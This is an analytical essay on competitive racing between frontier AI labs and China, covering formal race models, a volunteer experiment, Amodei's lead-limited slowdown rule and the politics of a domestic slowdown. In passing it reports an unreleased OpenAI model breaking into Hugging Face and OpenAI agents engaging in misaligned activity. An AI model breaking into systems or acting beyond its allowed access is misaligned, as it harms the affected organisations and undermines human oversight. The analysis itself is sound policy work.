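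If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, unless skill matters so much that every team still chooses full safety.

If all capabilities are public, a leader that is Δ ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. If it chose more safety than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. The leader is therefore reckless when its lead is narrow and becomes more careful as the lead widens.

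On average, knowledge makes this race more dangerous. When μ and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster with two teams is 50% if they know nothing and 67% if they know everything. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%, respectively.

If capabilities are public and all teams have equal enmity, only the second-placed team affects the leader's choice. If that team is American, a Chinese lab several months further back has no effect on that choice. If the teams' enmities differed, by the same reasoning the leader would respond to the rival with the smallest Δ/*e* (capability gap divided by enmity), which could be a lab much further behind that especially hates to lose.

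Reducing the prize for winning should also make a race safer. Under a windfall clause, firms promise to share any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that when no firm is clearly ahead, such a promise can in theory guarantee full safety while leaving every firm better off.

### Three labs with a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three domestic labs. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A lab that devotes a higher share finishes sooner, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything all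 three stood to gain.

Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime, so a slower lab understands more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. Gan calls the resulting reduction in danger the value of a month, *V*. In the main scenario, *V* falls as labs slow down, and they stop slowing when it reaches a certain hurdle. Under a common rule that sets one research share to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the hurdle is only *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. For a racing lab, it is

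*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term contains *N* because each lab creates only one *N*th of the danger, so slowing down alone removes only part of it. The second term comes from the contest, in which a faster lab takes winning chances from the others.

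With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
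| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months is an input to the model. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the three labs and the 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then set κ so that this would be their best choice. The 69 months is an output of the model, and it doesn't depend on κ or the size of the prize, because under a common rule no lab can improve its odds by speeding up. But it does depend on the 18 months, the 75% and other assumptions, such as computing power that doubles every six months. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value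 of κ produces the assumed racing speed.

### The contest and the shared danger

Racing labs go faster than the common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the danger it shares with the others. Gan estimates the importance of each cause by removing them one at a time, in both orders. Removing competition first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first takes full account of the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing competition afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing competition closes 65% of the gap.

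The order of removal matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize. The contest also matters less when the chance of catastrophe is lower. If that chance is 25% at full speed, the contest explains 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, or 44% on average.

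The size of the prize has a large effect too. If κ stays the same, the three labs devote 8% of their computing power to capability research when the prize is a quarter of everything at stake, and the maximum of 95% when it is three quarters.

### More labs, and one lab that slows down

In Gan's main calculation, adding a lab makes every lab race harder. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given speed doesn't grow with the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

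Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer as well as faster, because the firms put some of the extra resources into safety.

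These results don't justify counting every Chinese lab as one more competitor. In Gan's model, the racing labs are all level with one another, so adding a fourth is different from adding a lab that is half a year behind.

In both models, one lab's restraint can influence the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. Gan finds a limited effect. If one of the three labs alone adopts the common rule's research share, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would bring.

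In Gan's model, the White House Accord and its voluntary audits don't slow the race because each lab remains free to choose its own speed. The audits might still lead to more safety work. If every lab raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, and it would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the added safety by racing harder. With the same share devoted to safety under a common rule, the chance would be 4%.

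### A rival six months behind

Gan leaves foreign labs out, but the paper's contest formula can show how much the gap between a lab and its rival matters. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. If a leader has probability *p* of beating a single rival, *p* rises at a rate of κ*p*(1 − *p*) per month of additional lead. This rate is highest when the two labs are level. The table applies the formula to three values of κ, of which only the first is Gan's.

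| Effect of one month's head start on the odds | Level rival | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.08 (κ = 0.075) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Multiplied by 1.65 (κ = 0.5) | 12.5 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Multiplied by 2.72 (κ = 1) | 25 | 19.7 | 0.2 |

*Gain in the leader's chance of winning, in percentage points per month of extra lead.*

With Gan's value of κ, which measures how much a head start matters, a rival six months behind creates almost as much pressure as one that is level, though neither creates much. With a higher κ, the pressure from the level rival grows several times over, while the pressure from the one six months behind barely changes or disappears. The models therefore support the idea that close domestic rivals matter most, but only if a lead of a few months is a large advantage. Nobody has measured κ for real labs. It is probably low where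 customers can easily switch to a newer model, and high if the first lab to automate its own research can stay ahead permanently.

A distant rival matters more when the leaders consider a long slowdown. Suppose three American labs would finish in 18 months and one Chinese lab in 24. With Gan's κ, the Chinese lab has an 18% chance of winning. If the American labs agree to take 30 months instead of 18 and the Chinese lab doesn't slow down, its chance rises to 34%. If they take 69 months in total, it rises to 91%. A rule that is best for three American labs on their own could therefore look very bad to them once a foreign lab is competing too. This calculation assumes that the Chinese lab could keep its pace without new American models to learn from.

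A fuller model would include several firms in each of two competing countries, and each government could constrain only its own firms. None of the models described here has that structure.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any time. The level of AI capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only if the leading firm exceeds that level. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

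The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race past the limit. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each would gain by racing. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain a safe pace but not a permanent race. Between the two values, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

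In that middle range, a leader may wait at the safety limit while a follower catches up, if it expects the follower to stop there too. If it expects the follower to race on, waiting gives up the lead. In one of the paper's examples, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it waits for a rival that will race on and 0.3448 if it races immediately. An American lab could therefore slow down while a Chinese lab caught up, but it would need reason to believe that the Chinese lab would later respect the same limit.

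Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress for a time *L* can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. If the danger is moderate, the firms can sustain a safe pace only when *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside labs could shorten *L*. American labs could arrange this among themselves much more easily than with labs in China.

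Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another. Learning that a rival is close therefore only gives them a reason to cut safety. When firms can respond, being able to see a rival's progress also deters cheating.

Even then, transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide when to stop development for good. Both may race until disaster is certain if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if they have little trust that the other is rational enough to stop at all. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In both papers, Fudenberg and Koh say that their results might also apply to competition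 between the United States and China.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) rejects the idea that a large enough danger makes rivals hold back. In its model, firms race to deploy AGI even when they expect deployment to leave them worse off, because the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. The disagreement with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* probably depends on whether a firm that falls behind gets another chance to act. A firm has reason to be patient if it can see a rival speed up and then respond, but not if one breakthrough ends the contest. In that case, a foreign lab could frighten its rivals even with a measured lag of several months, especially if they doubted that they could see its best work.

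### An experiment with paired volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played a simple race in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also earned more in that round. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each time, and the player in front when it ended won a prize of 100 units, worth £2.

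A winner could lose everything, and the risk depended on how often they had chosen unsafe moves. The researchers capped this risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser always kept any earnings from the rounds.

Even with the 90% cap, players had an incentive to be slightly unsafe. If both players were always safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 units. A player who made one unsafe move against an always-safe opponent would have a 90% chance of getting the whole prize, for an expected 99 units.

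Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants did not behave more safely with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, choosing unsafe moves about 56% of the time in both groups. Their general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The researchers later added a group with a 10% cap, which chose unsafe moves 64% of the time.

The other findings are exploratory. The clearest is that participants tended to copy their opponents. In one of the main regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. But the association was weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

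The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the two most detailed regressions, players who were behind were more likely to choose an unsafe move if both players had just been safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of them (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). If a player had just made an unsafe move and the opponent a safe one, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction.

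If labs behave like these participants, they will react most to rivals whose risky choices they can see, whether domestic or foreign. The experiment can't show whether a rival matters less when the gap in the race is large, because every pair started level. It also had no group without a competitor, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. Only the winner faced the danger, so the experiment didn't test how people act when one player's recklessness can ruin both.

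In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and the pattern varied by model. Models that recalled the rules well sometimes tracked the race poorly and miscalculated payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how a company would react to a fourth or fifth rival.

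## Whether American labs would slow down without Chinese competitors

In January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis discussed on stage at Davos whether AI was arriving too quickly. Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence in roughly five to ten years and thought a slightly slower pace might be good, though it "would require some coordination". Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within a year or two, and said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, replied that Amodei could just slow down.

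Amodei said he couldn't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, it would become a question "of competition between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out". These quotations are from the World Economic Forum's speech-recognition transcript, which may contain small errors.

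Amodei was imagining that Chinese labs would lack the chips to keep up, not that they would disappear. He also left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which would have to agree to a slowdown just as Google would. He and Hassabis roughly agreed on the size of the Chinese threat. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), Hassabis put China's technology just months behind.

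### The lead-limited rule

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the objection that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American labs down "absolutely correct". He turned this view into a rule in his September 2026 essay. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the rule as saying that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei fears that those projects would take alignment risks that American companies are avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily.

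Together, these statements amount to a claim that American labs want to slow down and could agree on a pace among themselves, but cannot slow down much because of China.

The rule needs a single figure for the lead, and Bauschard doubts that one exists. China might have AI in more factories and phones while the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks China already leads in open-weight models, and notes that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. On that measure the United States has no lead to give up. But downloads show who has the most users, and Amodei worries about who has the most capable model. The estimates of four to seven months are a better guide to that.

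Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This is unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei mentions the danger of misaligned Chinese systems before he turns to obedient ones.

### What American labs did when China was far behind

If Chinese competition is what keeps American labs from slowing down, we would expect them to have moved more slowly when Chinese labs were further behind. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, writes that before DeepSeek R1 the United States appeared comfortably ahead, with at least four companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

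| Period | Distance to the best Chinese model | Behaviour of American labs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to March 2023 | No Chinese model would pass GPT-4 until May 2024 | OpenAI prepared ChatGPT's launch in 13 days; Google released Bard over reviewers' objections |
| Spring 2024 | About 14 months, the widest on record | OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into a week |
| Early 2025 | Up to 4 months after R1 | Some o3 testers had only days |
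| April to November 2026 | Roughly 4 to 8 months | Anthropic withheld a model and delayed a training run; OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a launch |

GPT-4o is the clearest case of an American lab rushing without a close Chinese competitor. OpenAI shortened the model's testing when no Chinese lab had yet matched a model OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Both companies that slowed down in 2026 did so when Chinese labs were much closer behind.

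In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No American frontier lab did, although a six-month pause would have fitted within the American lead, since Chinese labs needed 14 months to pass GPT-4.

One reasonable answer from someone who agrees with Amodei is that labs had less reason to slow down in 2023. Amodei compares trying to learn about alignment from that year's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

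Another answer is that nobody knew how large the lead was. Microsoft's president said in 2023 that a Beijing institute was only months behind, and people can worry as much about a rival they expect as about one that already exists. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, conceded that many people counted China out, but predicted that it could become competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". It also argued that every month of lead would matter for safety, because two sides in a tight race would abandon caution.

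Finally, Amodei's claim is conditional. He said that he and Hassabis could work out a pace if there were no Chinese competitors, but in 2023 neither was trying to do so.

American labs have moved quickly even when no Chinese lab was close. They might still slow down if their leaders were frightened enough to want to and Chinese labs were far behind, but the record can't settle this because the two conditions have never occurred together. The leaders of several American labs first called for a slowdown in 2026, when Chinese labs were close.

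### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a lab leads a rival by *L* months and then develops at a fraction *v* of the rival's speed. The gap closes by 1 − *v* months every month, so the lead lasts

*L*/(1 − *v*) months.

| Speed relative to the rival | Two-month domestic lead lasts | Six-month foreign lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 months | 60 months |
| 75% | 8 months | 24 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 12 months |
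| Full stop | 2 months | 6 months |

If a lab with a two-month lead over its nearest American competitor slowed to 75% of its rivals' speed, it would lose first place to that competitor after eight months but stay ahead of Chinese labs for another 16 months. Even if every Chinese lab closed, it would still lose first place after eight months. Two months is a generous estimate of the domestic lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch's index in October 2026, and a lab that is level with a rival falls behind as soon as it slows down.

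If all American labs slow down equally, their order doesn't change, and their six-month lead over China limits how much time they can gain. At 75% speed, they use up the lead in 24 months while making 18 months' worth of progress, a gain of six months. At 50% speed, they use it up in 12 months while making six months' worth of progress, again a gain of six months. The time gained always equals the lead, so Amodei can state his limit without choosing a speed.

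Domestic rivals therefore limit what a lab can do alone, and foreign rivals limit what American labs can do together. Amodei's remark at Davos rests on the assumption that the American labs would agree to act together.

Chinese labs might slow down if American ones did, because they learn from American models, but the table assumes they keep their speed. *America First*, an essay written after Kimi K3's release, calls it very plausible that slower American progress would also slow open models elsewhere, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Nobody has measured how much of the Chinese labs' speed comes from copying American work. If it were half, an American slowdown to 75% would reduce Chinese speed to 87.5%, and the six-month lead would last 48 months instead of 24.

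The same essay suggests that American labs could publish new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would give imitators less to copy and preserve the American lead. But it would do little to reduce the danger that prompted the calls for a slowdown, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

Self-improvement could also make these leads shorter than they look. If the best model speeds up work on the next one, a lab that loses the lead will progress more slowly than the new leader and may not be able to catch up even if it returns to full speed.

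### What would still block an American agreement

An agreement among American labs to slow down would raise an antitrust problem even if China had no AI industry, and the problem might be worse. Customers who disliked the slowdown could currently switch to Kimi or DeepSeek. Without those alternatives, the agreement would cover nearly the whole frontier market and look more like a cartel.

Investors would also still expect growth. Karpf describes a few companies racing for market share and "investor cash", and notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before its share sale. At Davos, Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether labs without a large parent company could keep going until their revenue arrived. He replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the last three years, to $10 billion in 2025, and that things would go well if it could produce the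 best models in the areas it focused on. A company with that business plan has to care about being overtaken by a competitor from any country.

Cheap open-weight models from Chinese labs limit what closed American labs can charge. Without them, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably earn more per customer and could pay for larger training runs. Higher profits would also attract new companies.

Those new companies are a problem for any agreement among the current leaders, because outsiders can catch up more easily when the leaders slow down. People who had left OpenAI founded both Anthropic and xAI. A researcher who disagreed with the agreed pace could also start a lab, and investors would have an obvious reason to fund the only one still going at full speed.

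To slow down, American labs would also have to trust one another. Rumours of an Anthropic chatbot reportedly helped push OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner, although Anthropic had decided to hold its model back. Musk and Altman have since faced each other in court. When Minton Beddoes asked at Davos about Google's recovery against OpenAI, Hassabis replied that the company was getting used to shipping its models "more and more quickly" and that he expected that work to continue. He did not mention China in that answer.

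The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry a few days before Amodei's September essay, accusing the two American companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves. This is one person's judgement, but Coxon had seen both companies from the inside.

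The response to the September essay partly tested whether the labs could agree. Altman and Musk endorsed it within hours. Hassabis called its direction "correct" but thought the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). By early December the companies had announced no common speed. This suggests that goodwill between chief executives is not enough to produce an agreement, but because China was still competing, it doesn't prove that the labs would have failed to agree without Chinese competition.

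### How a foreign rival can veto a slowdown

Congress could remove most of these obstacles with a law that slowed every lab in the country. The companies would not need an agreement, new entrants would face the same limit, and inspectors could check compliance so that labs would not have to trust each other. China affects the prospects for such a law more than it affects any lab's daily schedule, because fear of China makes the law harder to pass.

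American politicians from both parties have used the argument. Lawfare quotes Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it instead of burdening developers with European-style rules, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who feared losing the lead to China, also said that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold labs accountable but also to stay ahead of China, according to Reuters, as cited in the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

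Without a Chinese competitor, Johnson and Bessent would need a different argument for speed, and they could probably find one. Google asked for much the same freedom from state rules in 2025 while barely mentioning China, and supporters of fast development can also point to economic growth and medical research. But these arguments are less urgent, because a slowdown would mostly delay those benefits a little, whereas a lead lost to China might never be regained.

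That argument can work even if Chinese labs aren't close. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips partly because some people believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Those restrictions predate ChatGPT. So the political pressure might ease only if American officials came to believe that China could not catch up at all, not just that it was a year or two behind.

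Beijing can also block the global part of a slowdown by refusing to join. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility to Amodei's September essay, which combined the call for coordination with a request for tighter chip controls. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts doubted the two presidents would agree to slow down. The presidents did not reach an agreement.

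Many people inside the labs seem to want any slowdown to include China. According to IFP, an American think tank, their July letter asked the US government for international coordination to pace AI development. IFP recommends that the US use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to check that each side complies.

### Why a domestic slowdown may be too short

The AI Futures Project gives the most direct argument for needing China's agreement. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, even with AI's help, and if it does, no arrangement among American labs can provide enough time. Lifland reads Amodei as believing instead that the right choices could make the risks very small with little international coordination.

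The group itself estimates that if Chinese labs ignored the proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the resulting delay of 3.5 to five months in automating white-collar work could use up most or all of the American lead.

Lifland would have American labs resume research if a pause and negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence. The labs would go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. This fallback is close to the rule Amodei would start with.

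The argument depends on how much a few months of safety work can achieve. If six months of work on containment would prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a domestic slowdown is worthwhile even if it doesn't solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. If the main danger is a system that nobody will know how to control for a decade, six months would make little difference, and the problem of Chinese competition is unavoidable.

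### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the American advantage is much larger than a few months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says this advantage lies in computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one. He defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power labs use for it, while they continue to deploy AI.

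A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that, when the two have equally capable AI, the American lab works only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. On these figures, speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29% of its own computing power, or use 57% and still work 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest for safety and security.

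Even if American and Chinese AI were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States used the same amount for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment as China. That comparison counts the American research only once, but if three competing American labs each used that much, the ratio would still be 15.

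Parrack adds that a slower pace might not delay labs much overall if it prevented setbacks like OpenAI's. The company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Labs could also use the time to protect their models from spies, since a lead over China is worth little if China can quickly steal the models.

This estimate fits the recent past poorly. If American labs worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, the measured Chinese lag should grow by almost six months a year. Instead it shrank from at least nine months at the end of 2023 to between four and eight in 2026. Chinese labs may have made up the difference by copying, or the American advantage may be new, because computing power contributes more to research now that AI can do some of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports Anthropic's explanation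 that Chinese labs have stayed close through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. On that explanation, the American advantage in computing power becomes a lead only if the United States can stop those practices.

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If the United States had nine times as much computing power as China, any American lab with less than a ninth of the national total would have less than a unified Chinese project. Three labs that split the American total equally would each have three times as much as China, but cloud companies and many other businesses hold a large share of it.

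Another objection is that export controls might fail. One analysis cited by The Decoder puts Huawei's output at only 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. China would therefore struggle to close the gap with its own chips, but could close it faster by buying American ones. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group describes Washington as undecided between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing its controls strictly, and expects a policy somewhere between the two.

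The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the lead differ by several months, and a government that slowed development for seven months when its lead was only four would discover the mistake too late. Amodei's rule has the same weakness. A cautious government would have to keep any slowdown well short of the estimated lead.

Even if Parrack is right about the country's advantage, a single American lab can't use it to slow down alone without losing ground to domestic rivals. A lab that cut its research computing to 29% would keep pace with its Chinese counterpart, but by the same square-root rule it would work at only about 54% of the speed of an equally large American lab that made no cut. It would lose a two-month domestic lead in a little over four months. If the United States can slow down without falling behind China and its labs still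 don't, competition among those labs is a large part of the reason.

### Merging the American labs into one project

In an earlier analysis, Forethought considered removing domestic competition instead of Chinese competition, by combining the leading American labs into a single project. This might end the domestic race but intensify the one with foreign rivals.

A single American project would have no domestic competitor to overtake it, so it could use its whole lead over China to slow down without falling behind. Its managers would not need an agreement with anyone, and Congress could settle the antitrust question by authorising the merger. Parrack's figures imply that if the project controlled all American computing power, its research would be about three times as fast as a unified Chinese project's. The law would also have to stop researchers from leaving to found a competitor, or the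 domestic race could start again.

Beijing might not see a faster American project as a safety measure. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A national project would make that belief more likely. China could respond by pooling its own labs, which now compete mostly with one another, and the two governments would then be racing each other directly.

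Merging would also remove some protections that competition provides. Anthropic's "race to the top" works only if researchers and customers can choose a more careful lab. Evaluators can also learn from comparing several companies' methods. In a merged project, one group of managers would decide how much risk to take and would hold far more power than any lab has today.

A merger of American labs would have an uncertain overall effect on safety. It could lengthen the American lead by pooling chips and staff, but it could also turn a commercial rivalry into a national one. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model with public capabilities, a merger that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the merged project no more careful than the leading lab had been.
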